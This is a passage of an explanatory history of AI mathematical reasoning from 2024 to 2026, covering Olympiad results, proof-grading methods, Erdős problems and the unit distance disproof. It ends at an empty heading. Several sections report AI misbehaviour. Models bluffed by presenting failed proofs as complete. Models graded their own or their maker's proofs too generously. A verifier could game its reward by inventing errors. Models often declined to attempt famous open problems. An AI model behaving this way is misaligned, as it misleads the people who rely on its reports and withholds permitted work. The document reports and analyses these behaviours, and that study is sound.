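AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They scored 28 of 42 points, which is a silver-medal score and one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both IMO gold medallists, marked the solutions. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved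 the two combinatorics problems. In Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), Gowers called one of the constructions very impressive and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

The conditions differed from those for students in several ways.

People translated the problems into formal language by hand. One combinatorics problem was so awkward that experts failed to formalise it on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised three of the five non-geometry problems, the same three that AlphaProof solved. Hand translation was therefore probably not necessary for those solutions.

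Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then eliminated the wrong ones. With ten minutes of search per candidate, it disproved 99% and 98% of them on the two easier problems it went on to solve, but only 7% on the hardest.

AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds to solve its problem once it had the formal statement. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof trained on variants for two to three days, using many chips at once.

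The missing point means little because a program that outputs only complete proofs gets either seven points or none on each problem. Students often earn part of the marks for an incomplete argument, but the most the program could score by solving four problems was 28. On the other hand, the score doesn't show how a student with three days and a computer would have done.

### How broad was the skill?

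The systems of this period were broader than EQP. One trained network could work on algebra, number theory and undergraduate analysis without being retuned by hand for each problem. But performance was uneven even within competition mathematics. With its largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The automatic translator was also much worse at combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had less good material to practise on there. Planar geometry was missing altogether because mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state many of the problems. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research often involves creating new ones.

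There is almost no way to measure this period's best provers outside mathematics. AlphaProof took the state of a Lean proof and produced the next step, and AlphaGeometry's model had a vocabulary of 757 symbols, so neither could attempt an essay or a research plan. The general chatbots of 2023 and 2024 could attempt nearly anything, but they often multiplied long numbers incorrectly unless they could run a calculator program, and GPT-4 solved none of AlphaGeometry's 30 problems. The systems with the widest range were not the ones that were best at proofs, which is roughly what we would expect if skill at proofs came from easy checking and heavy practice. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) likewise attributes the growth of these provers to reliable checking, which let them generate huge training sets and search through enormous numbers of possible steps. This period fits the narrow reading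 better than any other in the record.

On the other side, GPT-f did better after training on ordinary web pages, which suggests that something learned from general text helps with proofs. Polu and Sutskever accepted that this might be mostly shallow knowledge of syntax but doubted that it was only that. Lample and colleagues found that mathematics papers alone were better preparation than a mixture that included other sources. These experiments examined how training on other text affects proving, but none tested whether practising proofs makes a system better at other work.

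General models were also taking over more of the process. In AlphaProof, Gemini translated the training problems, guessed the answers and wrote the variants, while the specialised network searched for the proofs. Google DeepMind tried a separate system, built on Gemini, that read the 2024 problems in ordinary language, without translation. The company said the results showed "great promise", but it didn't publish a score.

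## 2025: general reasoning models reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 two general language models outscored the pair of specialised provers that Google DeepMind had used at the Olympiad a year earlier. The new models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without a proof assistant. Lean had checked AlphaProof's attempted proofs during training, so the new models' developers needed another way to judge whether a proof was correct.

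### Rewarding right answers

The first reasoning models learned mathematics mainly from problems whose final answer a program can check. The AIME, an American school contest, is a typical source because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In a common version of the training, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes, say, 16 solutions to the same problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.
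3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right solution gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the solutions with positive scores more probable and the text of the others less probable.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem. But the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt's score then equals the average.

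*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models with rewards for correct final answers took them from poor to near-perfect scores on contests like the AIME within a year. The main weakness it describes is that a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning earns the full reward, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to compare.

Reasoning models can also use more computation when they answer, by writing for longer before settling on a solution or by making many attempts in parallel and combining or comparing them. OpenAI's Olympiad model did both. In *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the model's developers described going from seconds of computation per problem to hours. Noam Brown, one of the developers, pointed out that this slows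 research, since testing a model that thinks for a month takes a month.

### Right answers, wrong proofs

Little of this skill carried over to proofs at the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2025. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had each model try all six problems four times, starting within hours of the problems' release. Four judges with experience at or near national-team level graded the proofs on the contest's usual seven-point scale, with two judges for each problem.

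Seven of the 11 models the team eventually tested scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. The other four scored 19% (OpenAI's o4-mini), 22% (OpenAI's o3), 25% (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 30% (a May update of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek). They earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Three of these four models came out after the problems were public, so their scores are less reliable.

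Some of the mistakes look like effects of training on final answers. Models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. Many boxed a final answer when the problem didn't ask for one. One model, QwQ, correctly found that the answer to a problem was all even numbers, then boxed only 2. The models also almost always presented their proofs as complete, whereas a human contestant usually knows when a solution has failed.

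Petrov and colleagues then asked three models to grade the proofs, giving them a correct solution and the marking scheme. OpenAI's o3-mini awarded its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from the human judges. o4-mini came closer to the human scores but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. Training against graders like these would have rewarded proofs for sounding convincing.

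### Training a grader

OpenAI and Google DeepMind haven't published how they scored proofs in training. In a thread reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, wrote only that it meant going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) mentions new reinforcement learning techniques and extra training data that included proofs. DeepSeek published the fullest public account of how to score proofs in training in November 2025, but the other two companies may have done something different.

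Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from a contest mathematics website and had a model write proofs for them. Experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The team then trained a second model, the verifier, to list a proof's errors and predict the expert's score, with a higher reward for closer predictions.

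When grading a bad proof, the verifier could still earn the full reward by predicting a low score and reporting a nonexistent error to justify it. So the team trained a third model to check whether the reported errors were real, and made part of the verifier's reward depend on that check.

The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (a score for the accuracy of the self-assessment)

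A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0 if the model calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the model accurately describes what is wrong with it. This discourages the bluffing that Petrov and colleagues saw.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times, and kept a low score only if further checks confirmed the errors it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human graders entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with expert judgement.

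The finished model uses the same grading when it answers. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and examines each one 64 times. It takes the best 64 proofs, pairs each with eight of its examination reports, and writes a corrected proof for each pair. It stops when a proof passes all 64 examinations, or after 16 rounds, when it has written about 8,000 proofs. Human experts judged that its proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Both contests were over before DeepSeek published, so these scores are weaker evidence than results on new problems.

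Extra attempts at a proof are of little use without a way to check them. DeepSeek's model does part of the checking itself, and the scores it gave its own proofs were accurate enough to select ones clearly better than its average. This makes extra attempts useful on problems that nobody has formalised.

### July 2025: five problems out of six

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, right after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Both worked within the students' time limits, and OpenAI's model had no internet access or other tools.

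The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists to mark each of its model's proofs and counted a proof only if all three agreed. The organisers did not vouch for either company's methods. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and general tips on approaching IMO problems.

Released models did much worse on the same exam, scoring below 40% in tests by *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs models on new competitions. The best of them still outscored 99% of human participants in the contests the project covered. The tests on this exam were more generous than the March test on the USA Olympiad because models could write 32 solutions for each graded answer and pick one.

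In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the research group Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, to assess how impressive the score of 35 points was.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One spatial insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Trying obvious values |
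| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Working through many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

Problem 3, the hardest one the models solved, concerns functions f for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Setting a and b to the same number n immediately shows that f(n) divides nⁿ, and trying prime numbers next leads to the rest of the solution. On problem 1, a person can see that removing one line along the side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this.

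The task in Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be laid, without overlaps, on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one bare square. The natural guess is to leave the diagonal bare, which takes 4,048 tiles.

A small grid shows why that guess is wrong. On a 4 by 4 grid, leaving the diagonal bare takes six tiles. Suppose the bare squares are instead the second in the top row, the fourth in the next, then the first, then the third. Five tiles are then enough, with a 2 by 2 tile in the middle and four dominoes around it like the sails of a windmill. On the full grid, a larger pattern of this kind needs only 2,112 tiles. The contestant must find the pattern and then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. According to Epoch AI, no language model found even the right number. OpenAI's model used a lot of computing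 on the problem and then returned "no answer", which was an improvement on the false proofs confidently presented as correct in March.

The exam had no problem with a difficulty rating between 25 and 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, so the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had solved before. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals mostly showed better reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and each submitted five complete proofs in a row.

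### The 2026 Olympiad

At the 2026 contest, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), reported perfect scores. The IMO organisers graded RedNote's solutions, and the company said that no human helped the model while it worked. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was the lightest of a family of three. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

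A general model that anyone could use did as well. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 problems, in which an incomplete proof earned nothing and three past medallists reviewed the grading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, while the weaker models failed on problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. The software around a model also affected scores. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its maker's coding program and 32.0 in AutoFyn, a program that organises a model's attempts at long tasks.

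The method is also now public. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes a system built from three versions of one open model, which write, check and correct proofs in ordinary language. The system scored 30 points, enough for gold, and its makers released the training data and code.

The best AI scores at the three Olympiads from 2024 to 2026 were 28, 35 and 42, rising each year by seven points, the value of one problem. These even gains don't rule out acceleration, because the problems changed each year and 42 is the maximum score.

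### What mathematicians objected to

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that a model that produces many solutions and submits the best is like a group of students who work separately and hand in their strongest attempt. That is a good reason not to rank the 2025 models against individual students, but it matters less for judging what AI can do, since no person chose among the attempts.

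Her second objection was that research is a different kind of work, where a problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. She quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being unable to help any of the researchers there. Also, a committee picks Olympiad problems that it knows a well-prepared student can solve in an afternoon, whereas a conjecture may be false or out of reach of every known method.

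OpenAI's team agreed about the gap between contest problems and research. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Alexander Wei compared the hour and a half a student has for each Olympiad problem with the 1,500 hours a piece of research might take. He called the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize, "still very far away". The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the machine-checked proof that Alpöge found with Claude came out in November 2026, the year after the interview. Riehl and Wei were right that a contest medal did not show research ability, but the medal was also a poor guide to how soon that ability would arrive.

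Contest problems are also close to the problems the models are trained on. The 2025 problems were new, but they resemble many thousands of published problems in style, like those DeepSeek collected. Riehl found the models less reliable away from such material. Their answers tended to be right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of research. In her own field, every model she tried wrongly assumed that a piece of theory about ordinary categories (a kind of abstract structure) also holds for certain infinite-dimensional ones. She wanted AI proofs only if a proof assistant could check them.

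### What forecasters had expected

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated an 8% chance that an AI would win gold under contest conditions at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated at least 16%. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought a smaller change would be reasonable because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

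Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's power, might go from 30% to 50%. In the odds formula, these changes are ratios of 2 and about 2.3. He regarded gold as real but far from decisive evidence of acceleration.

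He had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and he planned a smaller change if one won gold without solving it. That happened in 2025, when the hardest problem under his rules was problem 6. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under his rules the hardest problem that year was problem 3, a combinatorics problem that AlphaProof missed.

In a 2022 reply to Christiano about gold, a former IMO silver medallist warned that some years' exams contain five problems that suit machines. A specialised program could score 35 on such an exam, he wrote, without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth problem. The 2025 exam nearly fit this description. The start-up Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, although it needed days.

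Forecasts for MATH, a set of contest problems with short answers, were further off. The best model scored 6.9% in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the test, paid professional forecasters to predict later scores. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that he had thought the forecasters too optimistic. Alexander Wei, then his student, predicted 30% by July 2025, the month Wei's own model reached gold level at the IMO.

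The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast closed, so the size of the forecast's error is partly due to luck. Models also beat the forecast beyond mathematics, scoring 68% instead of the expected 57% on a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. However, they did worse than forecast at recognising images altered to fool them.

Forecasters then adjusted. *AI forecasting two years in* recounts the predictions Steinhardt registered in 2022, and the next MATH score was near the middle of his range. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the typical forecast was about right on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. A forecast that is too low shows that progress was faster than expected, but not that it was accelerating. The good forecasts for 2025 fit a steep but steady trend,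 unless the forecasters had already allowed for acceleration.

### A broader method, tested on one kind of task

The best provers of 2024 could only prove theorems. In 2025 the proofs came from the same kind of models that answer questions and write code. OpenAI's core team of three spent about two months on the final push. Brown said the team had avoided building a system that could do only one task, and that OpenAI was already using the techniques in other systems or planned to. The team chose ordinary language over Lean because much more of the world's work can be reasoned about in words than in formal code.

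This is good evidence that the training method is broad, but weaker evidence that the resulting skill is. Harmonic's result shows that a prover working in Lean could solve the same five problems, so the score alone is little evidence that a system is general rather than narrow. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* argued that "no task-specific methodology" can mean a general method applied to a great many proofs, and that a model trained that way might be good only at proofs.

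The same discussion addressed OpenAI's claim that proofs are hard to verify. Brown argued that a proof runs to pages and takes experts hours to grade. Sceptics replied that any valid proof can in principle be translated into formal code and checked by machine, so success here is little evidence of ability on tasks that have no such test. Both sides are right about proofs, but DeepSeek's training never used a formal checker. It needed experts who could agree on a score and errors that a careful reader could find in the written proof.

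Many other tasks, such as finding the flaw in a legal argument or in the design of an experiment, meet those two conditions at least partly, so the method could apply to more kinds of work than AlphaProof's. Research plans meet them less well, because experts often disagree about which plans are promising, and the flaw in a bad one may become clear only from the results of the experiments.

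## October 2025 to August 2026: the first open problems solved

Open problems are a stronger test than contest problems because there is no known answer for a model to reproduce. From October 2025, companies and hobbyists reported that AI had solved open problems, though one of the first reports was wrong.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has listed them on a website since 2023. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about one that looked too easy to still be open, and it pointed to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more, and partial solutions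 to another eleven. People had already published all ten full solutions, but OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems.

### What "open" means

On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. Many of the problems are obscure, and a solution may be in a paper that never mentions Erdős. Google's Gemini found one such solution in a passing remark from 1981. Finding existing solutions is useful, but it tests how well a model searches the literature, not whether it can prove anything new.

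Two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, mistook a solved problem for an open one. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 by GPT-5.2, believing it to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user found that Erdős himself had settled the question in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Another Erdős problem, number 397, had already appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

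Barreto and Price succeeded with problem 728, a question about divisibility. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle, a Lean system from the start-up Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof. It wasn't clear at first that they had proved the version Erdős intended. After they consulted GPT-5.2 Pro again, Aristotle produced the final proof on 6 January. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of AI autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. The problem was minor, and known methods were enough to solve it.

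Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, where he cautions against comparing raw counts. The problems differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude, any "open" label is provisional, and people seldom report failed attempts. By February 2026, AI had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved, mostly by searching the literature.

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems labelled open and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains why 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs. Nine of the 13 were old solutions that Gemini had found, and only four, about 0.6% of the list, were new. Also, nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were really open.

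### Trying every problem on a list

In May 2026 Google DeepMind published a more informative test. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran one agent on all 353 Erdős problems that people had stated in Lean as open questions. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps and uses tools. It worked like this:

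1. The agent receives the problem in Lean, with a placeholder where the proof should go.
2. Gemini writes an outline of a proof. It can leave placeholders for intermediate claims that it hasn't proved yet.
3. Lean checks that the outline fits together, and Gemini uses the error messages to correct it. AlphaProof, the specialised prover from the 2024 Olympiad, tries to prove or disprove the remaining claims.
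4. A cheaper model compares outlines for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the agent usually continues from the better ones.
5. The search ends when no placeholder is left, or after 3,000 rounds.

The agent solved nine of the 353 problems, or 2.5%. One of them, problem 125, involves two lists: the numbers written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and those written with only 0s and 1s in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums of one number from each list always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. The agent proved that they do not, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4.

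Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computing, but that excludes the money spent on problems the agent failed to solve. If the agent had spent $300 on every problem (an invented figure, and probably too low for the failures), the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable was a significant expense.

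In its failed attempts, the agent often relied on one unproved claim that restated the problem in other words, even when told not to. It also relied on "known" theorems that don't exist. Lean rejected both kinds of attempt because neither was a complete proof.

Afterwards the team tried simpler agents on the nine solved problems. Gemini, a general model, solved all nine with only Lean's feedback, though it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof, the specialist system that had found the proofs at the 2024 Olympiad, solved none on its own, and agents built on smaller language models also solved none. Gemini's success without AlphaProof is evidence against attributing these results to a narrow prover with more computing power, although Gemini still had Lean as a perfect checker.

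Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on sequences such as the primes, and proved 44 (8.9%). Gemini had picked the conjectures from a pool of 2,649, with instructions to choose interesting ones that weren't famous and that suited automated proof, so 8.9% isn't a rate for open problems in general.

In August, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general models on the same 492 conjectures, giving them a few simple tools and at most $50 to spend on each conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, at an average of $10 per success, which is similar to what DeepMind's team had estimated for its own successes. The comparison isn't perfect, because DeepMind's mathematicians had checked that each of their 44 solved statements meant what it should, whereas Adamczewski used the statements as they were.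 Some of the 147 may therefore be mistranslations easier than the real conjecture. Still, a rise from 9% to 30% on a fixed list is much better evidence of progress than a growing list of successes.

Success rates also rose with spending, by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. On a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% with up to $200 for each. The newest models were only a few points ahead of the previous generation. But most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed over a third of them.

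### First Proof

Researchers can avoid the problem of forgotten solutions by asking questions whose answers they have just found and not yet published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this in a challenge called First Proof. They posted ten questions from their own research in various fields and gave AI systems about a week to prove the answers.

Even so, Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist on the team, had forgotten that an archived copy of his website contained a partial proof for his question. People who couldn't judge AI proofs themselves flooded the organisers with them. Lauren Williams, also on the team, said that 90% of the time a model would write something that sounded confident. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, looked over many of the submissions and found most of them bogus.

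OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company stressed that correctness is hard to establish in such specialised fields without expert review. It concluded that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, after initially including a sixth that turned out to be wrong. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising approach, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia worked without such help, and most of the experts who assessed its proofs accepted those for six of the ten questions.

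Five or six out of ten is far above the 2.5% for Erdős problems, partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. For each one, a mathematician had recently found a proof with existing methods. First Proof therefore tested whether AI could do pieces of a researcher's ordinary work, not whether it could get past the point where researchers were stuck.

### Ranking problems by importance

For its Open Problems set, Epoch AI tried to establish in advance how much each solution would matter. The set, introduced on its *FrontierMath* page, began with 14 problems in early 2026 and later grew to 50. Mathematicians contributed problems that people had tried and failed to solve, and placed each in one of four tiers: moderately interesting, solid result, major advance or breakthrough. They also guessed how long the best-suited expert would need for an even chance of success. The shortest guess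 was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years.

A program can check a proposed solution to each problem. One of the major advances would be to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetry, called M₂₃. A computer can quickly test any candidate, but no known method finds one that works. Before anyone had solved a problem, Epoch AI also published the reasons it might later discount a success. An old paper might already have contained most of the solution, a company might have run an enormous conventional search, or AI might turn out to be unusually good at problems that a program can check.

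By August AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly from the less interesting end of the scale, according to a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI. Epoch AI thinks 10% to 40% of the problems may have no solution of the required form, so the three could be 7% to 10% of the solvable ones. The tiers were useful because a count alone would not have shown that AI had solved almost none of the problems at the top of the scale.

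### The unit distance problem

In February, Scientific American reported that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface.

Placing n points in a row, one unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs at a distance of 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by choosing a longer distance and rescaling it to 1. On a grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edge has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 5² equals both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 at a distance of 1, which makes about 6n pairs. At a distance of 65 (5 × 13), such a point has 36 others, and at 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17) it has 108.

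Each new prime triples the number of partners but also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be wider. To keep the same proportions, the number of points must grow by a factor of 13², then 17², then 29². Because each tripling requires a larger increase in points than the last, the number of pairs grows faster than n but slower than n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), which left open the possibility of a much better arrangement.

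Bloom had singled this problem out only weeks before. AI had been solving easy Erdős problems, and some people had concluded that all Erdős problems were trivialities nobody had bothered with. On 16 April he replied with a list of ten that mathematicians had studied intensively for decades. The unit distance problem was the only one from discrete geometry. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians gave a simplified proof and their reactions. Bloom wrote there that he had expected AI to make progress on some of his ten problems eventually, but not within a month.

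#### An idea from number theory

The primes 5, 13 and 17 are useful because they can be factored in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i² = −1. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from zero. Each number produced this way is a step of length 1 between points, and more factors give more of these steps.

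OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of larger and larger number systems. In these systems a single ordinary prime can split into more and more factors, so the number of steps grows without larger primes. In the simplified proof, all the steps come from the prime 101. Each number is still one point in the plane, although the system as a whole behaves like a grid in many dimensions.

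Let f stand for the size of the system. The construction has at most Aᶠ points, and each has on average at least Bᶠ partners, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Price and reward now grow in step, so a set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, up to a constant, where

δ = log B ÷ log A

To take invented numbers, if A is 1,000 and B is 2, then δ stays at about 0.1 however large the system becomes. In Erdős's construction, the equivalent of δ shrinks towards zero.

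The argument needs infinitely many suitable systems, and most sequences of them become too sparse as they grow, which cancels the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build sequences that avoid this. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew this result well, but hardly anyone had expected it to matter for points in the plane.

#### Why people had missed it

According to Bloom, to find the construction a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture although Erdős always said it was true, believe that other number systems were worth the effort, and know enough of this specialised theory to finish. Few people met even two of these conditions. A model with a vast knowledge of the literature and no career at stake can meet all four.

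Timothy Gowers, one of the markers of AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon become obsolete, and was relieved to learn it was a disproof. A proof would have needed a major new idea, but a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things.

Gowers made this more precise by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints experts would need to rebuild it. For unit distance, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and then suggest a sequence of growing number systems. He guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture. He still wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal,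 "without any hesitation". He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away.

How the model was built also matters for judging the breadth of its abilities. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies. It wrote the argument in a single run. Unlike EQP in 1996, it started from a problem in ordinary mathematical language, and it connected two distant fields. OpenAI had tried it on a "collection of Erdős problems" but didn't say how many problems the collection contained or how many the model failed to solve.

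#### What people improved

The original proof gave no value for δ and used many primes. Will Sawin of Princeton University read it and saw that one prime was enough. The simplified version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but ignoring constants, it doubles the number of pairs per point only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, chose the number systems more carefully and raised δ to 0.014, so the doubling happens when n has 22 digits.

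Within days others improved the result, some with help from ChatGPT. A table of records, *Erdős unit distance exponent*, lists δ as having reached about 0.036 by 25 May. It also cites Sawin's finding that this method can't raise δ above about 0.243, so reaching the 1984 upper bound of one third would take a different idea.

Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) used related techniques to disprove another conjecture associated with Erdős, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. The conjecture says that a set of n numbers must have close to the maximum possible number of either different sums or different products. For example, the numbers 1 to n have few different sums but many different products, and the reverse is true of the powers of 2. The paper builds sets of real numbers that have fewer of both than the conjecture allows. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

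Bloom thought mathematicians had learned something about discrete geometry from the result, but less than they would have from a proof. It showed how much number theory can contribute to the subject but supplied no new geometric tools.

### A famous conjecture with a short proof

In July OpenAI marked the release of GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture says that any graph, meaning a network of dots joined by lines, has a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice, unless removing a single line would disconnect part of the graph. A triangular pyramid is an easy case because the outlines of its four faces use each of its six edges twice. A graph that can't be drawn without lines crossing has no such faces to use.

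The proof was short. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes it as combining methods people had already tried, with few new ideas. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students spend less time on it. He expected AI to find other easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

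The prompt fits that explanation. It instructed the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents, not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. Models often don't attempt a problem once they recognise it as a famous open one. Some of the successes of 2026 may therefore have depended on a prompt that got the model to try, and an earlier model might have managed them with a sufficiently insistent prompt.

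The unit distance construction was more surprising than this proof, but it also rested on existing theory. Epoch AI noted in July, on its *About FrontierMath* page, that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that building new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step further. Plenty of good human mathematics also applies known techniques, so the results weren't trivial, but this was the limit of what AI had shown by then.

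### Ten results in one day

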